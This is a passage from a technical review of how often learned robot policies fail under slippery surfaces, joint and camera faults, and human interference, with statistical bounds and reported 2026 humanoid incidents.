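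The same squeeze also failed on a 178 g bottle of hand soap in all four attempts. The soap bottle's surface or shape was probably the cause, because the squeeze had held the heavier water bottle. A current six times as high held both bottles every time but broke all ten eggshells.

Wang and colleagues then added microphone-like sensors and a learned detector for slipping and cracking. Their controller made a small test lift, tightened the grip if the object slipped, and tried again. It succeeded in 42 of 46 trials, compared with 33 for the light squeeze and 28 for the hard one. On a soap-coated glass beaker, it succeeded in all seven trials at 51 g but only seven of 11 at 167 g. *FORTE* (Shang, Seo and colleagues, 2025) also uses slip sensing to tighten the grip, and reports 91.9% success in 310 physical trials with 31 objects. Both systems can adjust to an unfamiliar surface, but their success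 rates apply to the objects the researchers chose.

Friction can also vary while the gripping force stays constant. *Soft Rigid Hybrid Gripper with Inflatable Silicone Pockets for Tunable Frictional Grasping* (2026) describes a gripper with inflatable pads, which probably increase friction by enlarging the area of contact. With the pads flat, the gripper never lifted the 200 g or 500 g steel weights in ten attempts per condition. Its success rate rose as the pads inflated.

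*Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) reports that 35 of 73 failures of a learned, touch-based grasping policy were slips during lifting. Because this is a share of failures, we can't infer from it how often the policy slips on a given surface or how often such surfaces occur.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two walking policies in simulation and ran them on a real Go2. One had trained only at a friction coefficient of *μ* = 1.0, and the other at values between 0.6 and 1.0. They performed almost identically on carpet. On a wet vinyl sheet, the first fell in three of ten trials and the second in none. The first policy would be expected to fall more often, but if both were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen to the first about one time in ten.

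Changing the floor can reverse which design performs better, so testing on one floor can lead a team to choose the wrong design for another. In *When to Waddle*, Gu, Oke and colleagues (2026) tested a small two-legged robot that repeated a fixed pattern of leg movements instead of using a learned policy. On slippery plastic (*μ* = 0.12), the robot walked faster with its weight placed high, at 0.23 to 0.26 m/s compared with 0.15 to 0.20 m/s otherwise. On rubber (*μ* = 0.45), the high weight cut its speed from about 0.11 to 0.04 m/s.

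*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a legged robot walking on oil-coated film, an ice rink and deep snow. Such demonstrations show that the robot can cross these surfaces, but give little idea of how often it would fall.

### VLA policies with faulty joints

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, with faults in the robot's arm. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In each condition they locked one of the arm's seven joints, restricted its range or increased its friction. They ran 2,000 episodes per condition, 500 in each of four task suites.

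Without a fault, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes. With one joint locked, it succeeded in 48.4% on average across the seven joints. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because an arm with a locked joint may be unable to reach the object. Increased joint friction leaves every position reachable, but the average success rate fell to 61.4% at 150 times normal friction and 55.1% at 300 times. These results do not show where the decline begins between normal friction and 150 times normal.

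Success rates differed widely between joints, which the averages do not show. At 300 times normal friction, π0.5 succeeded in 89.0% of episodes when the fault was in the sixth joint from the base and in 5.9% when it was in the fourth. A fault this severe in one episode out of 1,000 would contribute about 1 failure per 10,000 episodes if it were always in the sixth joint and about 9 if it were always in the fourth. Jo and colleagues measured only how often the robot fails when a joint has the fault, so a developer would need maintenance records to find out which joints wear and how often.

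The failures build up over an episode. In another simulated experiment, the researchers locked a joint for a number of steps and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards, because its errors had compounded and freeing the joint was no longer enough to recover.

In a small test on a real arm, π0.5 failed every attempt to pick up and place a bowl when either of two joints was locked. In simulation, it had succeeded in over 85% of episodes with the same-numbered joints locked. The arms and tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the simulated success rates cannot be carried over to another robot.

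### ROBOGATE's map of friction and mass

A tester has to vary the conditions deliberately to find a threshold. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) did this with a simulated arm that picked up and moved objects, varying friction between 0.05 and 1.2, mass between 0.05 and 2 kg, and six other properties, including the object's size and shape and the number of obstacles. The first 10,000 episodes covered the ranges evenly. Another 10,000 concentrated on regions where the success rate had been between 30% and 70%, since these contain the boundary between mostly succeeding and mostly failing.

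Success rose from below 10% at the lowest friction to above 70% at coefficients over 0.8. This is a slope instead of a sudden step, partly because each point averages over many sizes, shapes and positions, each of which may have its own threshold. Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which half the attempts succeed, with *m* in kilograms:

*μ*\* = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. With a constant squeeze, the two-finger formula would require ten times as much friction for ten times the mass. The fitted boundary rises much less, presumably because the gripper lost the object in only about a quarter of the failures. Most of the failures were timeouts, collisions and missed grasps.

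The map describes a scripted controller, so a learned policy could have quite different boundaries. Kim also tested seven VLA models in 68 scenarios, and every model failed in every scenario, including the 20 under ordinary conditions. One of the models had scored 97.65% on LIBERO tasks in a different simulator, which suggests that differences between simulators caused many of the failures. Because the models failed under all conditions tested, the results can't be used to find a friction threshold at which they start to fail.

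The 33.3% success rate over the first 10,000 episodes does not predict the success rate in a warehouse, because the evenly spread episodes include far more heavy and slippery objects than most warehouses handle. To estimate that rate, the developer would have to weight each region of the map by how often its objects occur in the warehouse.

None of the experiments in the table measured an exposure rate.

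| Experiment | Setting | Controller | Failure measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmar and Roennau, roof tiles | Physical | Manufacturer's | Angles at which the robot fell |
| Wang and colleagues, grasping | Physical | Scripted, with learned slip detector | Conditional rate, 4 to 15 trials per condition |
| *Soft Rigid Hybrid Gripper with Inflatable Silicone Pockets for Tunable Frictional Grasping* | Physical | Constant squeeze | Conditional rate, 10 trials per condition |
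| Naik and colleagues, wet vinyl | Physical | Learned | Conditional rate, 10 trials per policy |
| Gu and colleagues, plastic and rubber | Physical | Fixed leg pattern | Neither rate, only speed, energy use and foot movement |
| Jo and colleagues, joint faults | Mostly simulated | Learned (VLA) | Conditional rate, 2,000 episodes per condition |
| Kim, friction and mass map | Simulated | Scripted | Conditional rate, 20,000 episodes in all |

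### Training over randomised friction

Developers who train policies in simulation can easily vary friction. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws properties such as friction and mass at random, often afresh for each episode. A policy trained on slippery floors may learn steps that hold on all of them. A policy with a memory of recent sensor readings may also learn to recognise a slip and adjust. Naik and colleagues trained each of their flat-ground policies in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card by running 8,192 simulated robots at once, which is far more trials than a laboratory could run in that time by drying and re-wetting a real floor.

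In the grasp example, a policy that trains on 0.5 kg objects with friction coefficients randomised from 0.3 to 1.0, and cannot sense friction, has to squeeze with at least 8.2 N to hold all of them. At *μ* = 0.2, holding the object takes 12.3 N, so the policy still drops it. Randomisation has moved the failure threshold to roughly the bottom of the trained range. Extending the range to 0.1 would require 24.5 N, enough to crush many things that a kitchen robot handles.

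Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that developers therefore have to balance a wide range of training conditions against good performance, and that the real robot and its surroundings should ideally lie within that range. Two humanoid projects, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026), varied the coefficient of static friction, which resists the start of a slip, between 0.3 and 1.6. *ODYSSEY* (2025) used 0.4 to 2.0 for a four-legged robot. The plastic sheet in Gu and colleagues' experiment, at 0.12, was more slippery than any surface in these ranges, though its coefficient would differ with another robot's feet.

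Outside the trained range, a policy may keep working for a while or fail at once, and which will happen cannot be predicted from its training. Naik and colleagues do not report the friction of their wet vinyl, so their ten trials without a fall may have been inside or outside the range of 0.6 to 1.0.

Real conditions can also differ from the simulation in a property that nobody randomised. The same researchers tested the varied-friction policy on a slope, which it had not encountered in simulation, and it fell in some of its ten trials. A policy trained without any randomisation fell in nine. Both had performed about equally well on level ground in the same facility.

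Cha and colleagues note that some simulators model motors too simply or do not let developers vary the softness of a contact during training. Widening the friction range cannot make up for these limitations. They use random neural networks to add varying disturbances to the simulated joints, to prepare the policy for errors that the simulator's own settings cannot produce.

Training on low friction may also fail. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports that training policies to insert a rod into a hole was stable only when the gripper pads had a friction coefficient of 2, not 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The simulator used the higher of the two surfaces' coefficients, so pads set to 2 would have gripped even an oily object very well.

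A policy trained over a wide range of friction still has to be tested over that range. *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* switched off all randomisation for its evaluation, in which one method completed 2,026 of 2,048 simulated runs. That 98.9% completion rate does not measure performance on slippery floors. To find the friction at which a robot starts to fall, a tester would have to lower the friction step by step, past the bottom of the trained range, and then measure the friction of the floors where the robot will work.

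## Failures when sensors degrade

A sensor fault changes the movements that the policy computes, even though the floor and the objects stay the same. A wet floor instead changes what happens when the robot moves.

Many manipulation policies use images from two cameras. A *scene camera* views the whole workspace from a fixed position, and a *wrist camera* sits beside the gripper. Some also read the arm's position and how far the gripper is open (*proprioception*). The network accepts any image of the right size, so it still outputs a movement if a camera's cable fails and every pixel turns black.

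### Missing images and misleading ones

Some faults are obvious from the image alone. A camera that loses power gives a black picture, and a few lines of code could detect this and stop the robot. Other faults produce plausible but misleading pictures. A frozen camera repeats an old image, a slow network delivers one late, and a camera knocked sideways takes sharp, current pictures from the wrong position. Software can catch frozen and late images by checking when the camera took them, but that check doesn't detect a knocked camera or dirt that builds up over weeks. A separate safeguard that uses the same camera would receive the same misleading images as the policy.

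Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared black images with frozen ones in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They ran π0.5 and NVIDIA's VLA model GR00T on simulated LIBERO tasks with one camera faulty and the other working. In one suite, with 150 episodes per condition, π0.5 succeeded in 95.3% of episodes without a fault, 21.3% when the wrist image was black from the start, and none when it was frozen.

The frozen image also led to far more collisions than the black image. The robot pushed some other object more than 2 cm in 42.7% of episodes, compared with 5.3% for the black image. In 36.0% of episodes, contact force stayed above 100 N for at least a quarter of a second, which never happened with the black image. During the first second, the policy's commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with live images, but after two and a half seconds the two were almost unrelated. Presumably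 the policy kept commanding movements that suited an arm still in the position shown in the frozen image.

Black images carry a separate risk that the robot will drop an object it has already grasped. When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes, while a version trained without proprioception dropped it in 28.7%. The effect of a blackout also depends on when it starts. π0.5 completed 77.3% of episodes when the blackout began after the gripper closed, because by then it had already done the part of the task that most needs the wrist camera.

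### Losing one of two cameras

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) is a benchmark that alters the images a policy receives during a task. It tests six models in about 196,000 simulated episodes and adds 200 physical trials on a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm. The physical trials used π0.5 and LaWAM, a model that also predicts how the scene will change. Each policy attempted a pick-and-place task and a task that required moving an object across the table, with ten trials per combination of policy, task and condition.

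Without a fault, 36 of the 40 trials succeeded. When the scene camera's image was replaced with a black one, only one of 40 succeeded, although the wrist camera still worked. When the target was missing from the scene image but visible to the wrist camera, as if something had blocked one view, three of 40 succeeded.

In the simulated episodes, different policies depended on different cameras. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of episodes with only the wrist view and 2% with only the scene view, while LaWAM succeeded in 1% with only the wrist view and 35% with only the scene view. A developer who adds a second camera as a backup may therefore end up with a policy that needs both.

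Suh and colleagues got a very different result when π0.5 controlled a WidowX, a small research arm, to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, nine of ten with the scene camera black, five of ten with the scene camera frozen, and none with either fault in the wrist camera. A version without proprioception failed all ten trials with the scene camera black. A similar difference between policies, or differences in the tasks or camera positions, might explain the conflict with *LIBERO-VPro*. With the same fault, a model under the same name failed one time in ten in one laboratory and 19 in 20 in the other, so a developer cannot take a conditional failure rate from someone else's robot.

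### Late images

Every policy acts on slightly old images, because sending an image and computing a response take time. Simulated tests usually hide this delay. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) notes that the simulator pauses while the policy computes, and therefore adds the delay artificially.

*Homeward* (2026), which studies shifted and drifting cameras in simulation, reports that acting on images 0.25 seconds old lowered the success rates of ordinary policies by 15 to 48 percentage points. The robot had already left the position from which the policy planned, so it repeated movements it had just made. With the paper's correction for camera drift in use, the success rate fell by at most 3.3 points when the robot stood still for the same quarter-second while the policy computed.

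Stopping to wait for each new plan works less well when objects move. In a *VLALagBench* (2026) test with a 200-millisecond delay, π0.5 had to handle a target moving at 0.1 m/s. It succeeded in 48.5% of attempts when the robot stopped to wait and in 81.5% when the robot kept moving in the meantime.

On physical robots, the effect of delay depends on the task. When *LIBERO-VPro* delayed the scene image by one planning cycle, π0.5 succeeded in two of ten pick-and-place trials but in all ten trials of a shorter task. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) added network delay to a Franka arm that put a toy bear in a box. The existing method VLASH succeeded in all ten trials with no added delay, six with 400 milliseconds and none with one second. The paper's own method succeeded in eight of ten with one second.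 If a robot's policy runs on a remote server, its failure rate could therefore change with network delay even when the robot itself stays the same.

### Darkness, dirt and shifted cameras

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, disturbed a real robot's vision physically. An operator switched off the room lights or put a mesh over the lens of the overhead camera about 30% of the way through a task. The robot was an inexpensive SO-101 arm running SmolVLA, a small VLA policy. It attempted three tasks, with 20 trials for each task, condition and method. These are the results for the unmodified policy:

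| Task | No fault | Lights off | Mesh over lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two toy cats in cups | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stack one block, put another in a cup | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Both faults ruined the first task. Darkness had hardly any visible effect on the second. The third shows why a weak policy is difficult to test. Even if darkness made no difference, all four successes would fall among the normally lit trials about one time in 19. The policy was already failing so often that any further harm would be hard to detect in 20 trials.

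Of these tests, the mesh most closely resembles a dirty lens, but unlike real dirt, it appeared suddenly and covered the lens evenly. The robot also paused for three seconds while the operator put the mesh in place.

A camera that has moved on its mount may be the worst case for a policy that reads images directly, because nothing about the picture looks faulty. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real robot with the camera in a position not used in training. A policy trained on several other viewpoints succeeded in five of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task that needs fine alignment. Training it to produce consistent movements across viewpoints raised this to 14 of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at closing a laptop lid, which is a larger target and guides the hand once it makes contact.

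*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compared these faults on the same tasks in simulation, using LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and sensor noise. On one suite, π0.5 succeeded in 98.8% of ordinary episodes, 98.6% with changed lighting, 93.2% with noisy images and 69.7% with a changed camera. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.8% to 91.1% with changed lighting, 70.2% with noisy images and 43.4% with a changed camera. Both were much more sensitive to camera position than to lighting. However, the lighting changes left the scene visible, so we can't infer from them how either model would perform in the dark.

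### Rougher movement in trials that succeed

Higham and colleagues focused mainly on the episodes that succeeded. For each one, they measured how long it took, how far the gripper opened and closed in total, and the *jerk*, or how quickly the arm's acceleration changes. High jerk means abrupt movement, which wears out joints and could spill a full cup.

With a changed camera, π0.5 and another policy, VLANeXt, had nearly the same success rates on one suite, 69.7% and 68.0%. But in π0.5's successful episodes, the typical task took 22.5% longer than normal, with 24.1% more jerk and 37.8% more gripper movement. The increases for VLANeXt were 4.2%, 3.2% and 2.5%. In one example, π0.5 dropped a bowl and picked it up again, and the episode still counted as a success.

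A robot's success rate can also stay high while its movement gets worse. On a different suite, noisy images reduced π0.5's success rate only from 99.4% to 95.6%, but jerk in the successful episodes rose by 12.8%. Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and disturbance, larger drops in success rate tended to go with rougher movement, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. A developer could therefore monitor jerk or gripper movement as an early sign of trouble, though this would miss some faults.

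These figures may understate the harm because they leave out failed episodes. If a fault turns clumsy recoveries into failures, the remaining successes will look cleaner. Higham and colleagues suggest this is one reason successful movements became more uniform under some disturbances. All their results come from simulation, but Suh and colleagues saw something similar on the physical WidowX. The robot touched something it should not have in two of its nine successes with a black scene image, and in none of the ten trials without a fault.

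### Methods that recover some performance

A developer can train a policy on the fault itself. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with black in 20% of the training examples. This also helped with frozen images, raising success from 2.7% to 53.0% for the scene camera and from none to 30.0% for the wrist camera. But for a policy without proprioception, training on black wrist images increased unwanted contact when the wrist image froze, from 5.9% of control steps to 10.0%. They also replaced the policy's internal representation of the faulty image with an average taken from normal training images. With a black scene image, this raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. A developer who measured only task success would have missed the increases in unwanted contact and disturbed objects.

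Lee and colleagues try to adapt the policy during the task, without knowing the fault in advance. Their policy plans 50 movements at a time, carries out the first 25, and normally discards the rest. If the lights go out, the unused movements still come from a plan made with a clear image. The method adjusts a small set of parameters until the plan computed from the dark image agrees with these unused movements, and repeats this at each new plan.

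Across the two physical faults and three tasks, the method raised the number of successes from 16 to 31 in 120 trials. Without a fault, the unmodified policy succeeded in 30 of 60 trials. The method therefore recovered a little over a third of the lost success rate, but the adapted robot still failed in about three quarters of trials.

The method depends on detecting the fault. It starts adapting when the image changes by more than a threshold, which Lee and colleagues set using only recordings made under normal conditions (20 per policy in simulation). The detector raised a false alarm in 26.5% of SmolVLA's fault-free episodes, although this barely affected their success. With GR00T, it missed 246 of 1,000 episodes with corrupted images, and most cases of motion blur and fog.

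Adapting also doesn't help if the fault is there from the start, as when a robot begins the day with a greasy lens, because the robot has no earlier plan from a clear image. Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that adapting left the success rate almost unchanged. On a data-centre processor, each plan takes about 560 milliseconds with adaptation instead of 135, and the robot waits while it adapts.

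*Retrieve to Act* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a policy's movements using similar ones from its successful training demonstrations. It finds these from the robot's recent movements and the policy's current plan, not from the images. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised GR00T's success rate from 65.2% to 80.5% with changed cameras and from 83.1% to 91.1% with noisy images. The gains for π0.5 were smaller, and its success rate with changed lighting fell slightly. A separate network, trained on artificial noise, sets how much weight the demonstrations get. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that it may not correct errors unlike that noise. Their physical trials changed the arm's starting position but not its cameras, so it is unclear how well the method handles a real sensor fault.

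### A dangerous fault of unknown frequency

Ten trials are very few for showing that a robot is safe, but they can be plenty for showing that a fault is dangerous. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound, with failures in place of successes. When all ten trials fail, it gives a lower limit for the conditional failure rate *r*:

lower 95% bound on *r* = 0.05^(1/10) = 74%

The table gives the corresponding bounds for some of the physical tests.

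| Fault | Policy and task | Success without fault | Success with fault | Lower 95% bound on conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene image black (*LIBERO-VPro*) | π0.5, pick-and-place | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 74% |
| Scene image black (*LIBERO-VPro*) | π0.5, moving an object | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 61% |
| Scene image black (*LIBERO-VPro*) | LaWAM, either task | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 74% |
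| Scene image late (*LIBERO-VPro*) | π0.5, pick-and-place | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 49% |
| Scene image frozen (Suh and colleagues) | π0.5, block in bowl | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 22% |
| Lights off (Lee and colleagues) | SmolVLA, cats in cups | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 78% |
| Lights off (Lee and colleagues) | SmolVLA, stacking | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 86% |

The last row has the highest bound, but the policy usually failed that task even with the lights on, so darkness accounts for little of the high failure rate.

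None of these tests measures the exposure rate *w*, because the researchers caused every fault themselves. After ten failures in ten trials, the fault's contribution to the overall failure rate lies between 0.74*w* and *w*. Another 90 failures in 90 trials would narrow this range to between 0.97*w* and *w*, but the extra trials are hardly worth running when nobody knows whether the camera fails in one episode in 1,000 or one in a million.

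Very little field data has been published on sensor degradation in learned robots. In *Results of the Survey* (2017), robotics developers ranked hardware faults among the most frequent causes of failure, but they answered from memory, and the survey predates today's policies. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 fault incidents on 22 robots during a run in which 96 robots practised packing phones for 9,834 episodes. Nineteen incidents involved computing or the network, nine involved hardware, and in two the robot was not ready. One robot lost the connection to the motion sensor in its base and needed an 11-minute restart.

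Sensor faults belong to the hardware group, so they caused at most nine interruptions, or about 0.9 per 1,000 episodes. If the incidents were independent, the 95% upper bound is 1.6 per 1,000. But the count covers only faults that interrupted a robot. A smeared lens or a shifted camera would have appeared in the records as a series of failed attempts to pack a phone, with nothing to identify the cause.

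For such faults, exposure depends on how long they last as well as how often they begin. Suppose something knocks a robot's camera once in 10,000 episodes. If the robot detects this and stops after a single episode, *w* is 1 in 10,000. If nobody notices for 200 episodes, *w* is 2%. With a conditional failure rate of 83%, as in the headphone-stand trials, the robot has about one such failure in 10,000 episodes in the first case and about 167 in the second, most of them in one continuous stretch.

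## Failures when people interfere

People, unlike floors and cameras, change their behavior in response to how well a robot works. A shop assistant who has seen a robot arm stop every time somebody reached past it may start reaching past it without looking, so the robot's good behavior can increase the exposure rate.

Suppose that in the first week somebody reaches into the workspace in 1 episode out of 1,000, and the arm hits the hand in 1% of those, or 1 episode in 100,000 overall. A few months later the staff trust the arm and reach in during 1 episode out of 50. The arm now hits a hand in 1 episode in 5,000, 20 times as often, although the policy and the conditional failure rate are the same. Even a careful count of reaches in the first week would have given the right exposure rate only for that week.

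A robot can also make interference rarer. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a Japanese shopping mall where children blocked its path and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers programmed the robot to predict such situations and leave before they developed, and the abuse became less frequent.

How people treat a robot depends partly on how it behaves, so testers have no fixed mix of human behaviour from which to draw trials. Records from one version may not show how people would treat a faster or more cautious one.

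### Stand-ins for people

Testers must not injure volunteers, so they use substitutes for people. A padded force sensor measures how hard the robot presses, and pressure-sensitive film shows how the force is spread. These measurements are repeatable, but each applies only to one part of the robot hitting one imitation body part at one speed. The tester chooses all three, so the measurements can't be used to estimate how often the robot would hit someone.

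Haddadin and colleagues (2007), in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, drove a lightweight robot arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s and found very little risk of serious head injury. But carmakers developed these dummies to study severe injuries, so a low reading does not rule out a cut or a bruise. A head trapped against a wall needs a separate test because it cannot move away from the arm.

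Staged disturbances test the opposite case, in which a person pushes the robot. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a humanoid that stayed upright when hit by a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. The paper estimates the push at up to about 50 newton-seconds, roughly all the ball's momentum on impact. A push of that size would change the speed of a 30 kg robot by 1.7 m/s. A ball gives every robot much the same push, which is useful for comparing controllers, but the test does not cover a person who holds on to the robot's arm or falls over with it.

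Tests with simulated people are even easier to repeat. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has tasks in which the robot works beside a simulated person and others in which it must avoid a stationary hand. A policy that avoids a stationary hand may still hit a moving one.

### Moved objects and changed instructions

People often interfere without touching the robot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Recovery* (2026), using the policy π0.5 on a physical arm. Halfway through a task, the software froze the arm, an operator moved all three objects on the table, and the policy resumed. It succeeded in four of 20 episodes. Without interference, it succeeded in 19 or all 20 of 20 episodes, depending on the task.

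With 16 failures in 20 episodes, the lower 95% bound on the conditional failure rate is 60%. If customers rearranged the table in 1 of every 100 episodes, that rate would mean at least 60 failures per 10,000 episodes. The bound assumes that customers move things as the operator did and take their hands away before the arm starts again. Freezing the arm protected the operator, but it also meant that the test excluded the moment when the arm was most likely to hit a hand.

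A person can also change the instruction partway through a task. π0.5 succeeded in six of 20 episodes when the new instruction named a different object, one of 20 when it required a different skill, and one of 20 when it conflicted with what the robot had already done. In a fifth condition, software twisted the arm's joints to imitate a knock, and π0.5 succeeded in nine of 20 episodes.

Across these five conditions, 21 of 100 episodes ended in a collision or an emergency stop by the operator. The collisions were with the table and objects, not people, but an arm following an outdated plan could also hit someone's hand. The other 58 failures involved neither a collision nor an emergency stop, so the success rate alone does not show how many failures were dangerous.

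Zhang and colleagues' recovery method raised the number of successes from 21 to 90 and reduced the collisions and emergency stops to five. It simulates how the policy would continue from an earlier state, then moves the arm, and sometimes the objects, to a position from which that continuation should work. The median recovery took 9.7 seconds of planning and 8.8 seconds of movement. The operator rearranged the table only once per episode, but a customer could easily move something again during the recovery.

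Policies also differ in which kinds of interference they handle well. In the same paper's simulated tests, the policy X-VLA succeeded in 60.5% of episodes after a knock to the arm and 6.2% after the target moved 12 cm. The figures for π0.5 were 37.0% and 43.8%. If these were the only two kinds of interference, X-VLA would be the better choice where knocks made up more than about 62% of cases, and π0.5 otherwise. A developer therefore needs to know what people will do to choose correctly, and that may change once people get used to the robot.

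Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, tested whether the timing of a change matters. Each simulated case runs three times: undisturbed, with the change in place when the instruction begins, and with the change made while the robot is moving. For changes to the scene or the robot, such as a moved block or a pushed arm, timing made no detectable difference to success. A tester who only wants a success rate might therefore move the objects before the robot starts, which is safer, but this would not work for measuring collisions with a moving hand.

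Ten policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 percentage points in these tests, far less than π0.5 lost when the operator rearranged the table. The simulated changes were milder and included altered lighting and textures. The average loss is also smaller because cases in which the change could not take place kept their undisturbed result. The harm extended to the next instruction, which a test that ends after one task would not show. Even when a policy completed the disturbed instruction both with and without the change, the change made it 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one.

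Moving an object slightly can make a policy fail. In *ForkCast*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) moved the target 4 cm in simulation, and π0.5's successes fell from 16 of 30 episodes to 3. Their recovery method raised this to 10. They also ran 30 physical trials per method and setting, which compared clear and restricted views of the scene but did not test moved objects.

*ARSTAG* (2026) shows an operator moving bricks and screws while a physical robot reaches for them. The robot then grasps them in their new positions. These recordings were selected and are separate from the paper's 40-trial success count, so they do not measure how often the robot succeeds.

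### Pushes and people in the workspace

In *ReLoco* (2026), people disturbed a physical humanoid while it walked or ran under a learned policy. The robot kept or resumed its commanded movement in all 20 scored trials, which gives an upper bound of 14% on the rate of failing to do so. But in four of those trials it fell to the ground before getting up. For someone standing beside the robot, a fall is itself a failure, and four falls in 20 trials give an upper bound of 40% on the fall rate.

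The experimenters also recorded a kick that triggered the robot's hardware protection, but left it out of the 20. Counting it as a failure to carry on would make the result one failure in 21 and raise the bound from 14% to 21%. Excluding it may be reasonable when studying the policy, but a person near the robot would still be exposed to whatever happened next.

Fall rates also depend on how hard people push. *iGPC* (2026) simulated a humanoid that could steady itself by grabbing a rail, with 512 trials for each range of push strength. It fell in 4.9% of trials when the pushes changed its speed by 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, and in 17.2% at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. For a mix of the two, the overall rate would be 6.1% if one push in ten were in the stronger range and 11.0% if half were.

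Experiments with a person inside the workspace of a moving arm are much smaller. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, ran π0.5 on a physical arm with a separate program that altered its movements to avoid obstacles. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The robot completed two pick-and-place tasks, and the program's safety measure never reached the value that indicates a collision. Even if the two tasks were independent, two successes would give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The trial does show that the system runs fast enough on real sensors.

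Wilkinson and colleagues note that the program can handle obstacles only up to a certain speed. It updated its map 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 m/s would travel 5 cm between updates. A fast hand could also require the arm to retreat faster than its motors allow.

| Experiment | Interference | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Operator moves three objects while the arm is frozen | Physical | 4 successes in 20 |
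| Zhang and colleagues | Software imitates a knock | Physical | 9 successes in 20 |
| *ReLoco* | People disturb a moving humanoid | Physical | 20 recoveries in 20, including 4 falls |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Person and ball enter the workspace | Physical | 2 tasks completed in 1 trial |
| Wen and colleagues | Target moves 4 cm | Simulated | 3 successes in 30 |
| *iGPC* | Two pushes, stronger group | Simulated | 88 falls in 512 |

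### Humanoids in public

In early June 2026, a video spread showing a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicking a young boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), citing Shanghai Daily, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and reports that the boy was not seriously injured. His mother complained that the staff reacted slowly. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, gives the robot's weight as about 70 pounds (32 kg). According to the article's subheading, engineers say the robot worked "as intended", but the text names no engineer and does not mention the claim again.

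It is less clear what controlled the robot. The parents said that staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, but this claim is unconfirmed. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick, and that such shows use programmed moves.

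On either account, a person chose the kick, in advance or at the time. A learned controller may have kept the robot balanced, but it did not choose the movement. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often learned policies harm people. It is better evidence about people's exposure to robots and the distance kept between them, because a child could get within a leg's length of a robot that was performing kicks.

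Other reports from 2026 leave similar doubts. Lim mentions a G1 whose swinging arm injured a child during a dance in Shanxi in March. NDTV describes a robot that fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and then made kicking movements near the performers. NDTV attributes this to confusion caused by the crowd, but a robot that continued a fixed routine after falling might look much the same.

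Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two more cases. During a demonstration in China, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. If he needed the remote to stop the robot, the first kick left him unable to stop it before the second. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until employees stopped it. Adevărul notes that programming, contact sensors or remote control could each explain this behaviour.

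A failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents because nobody has published how many hours the robots operated. If two children were injured in 10,000 hours of performances, the rate would be one injury per 5,000 hours. If they were injured in a million hours, it would be one per 500,000. The number of injuries is also uncertain, because a video of a robot kicking someone can get millions of views, but a company may never disclose a bruised arm in a warehouse.

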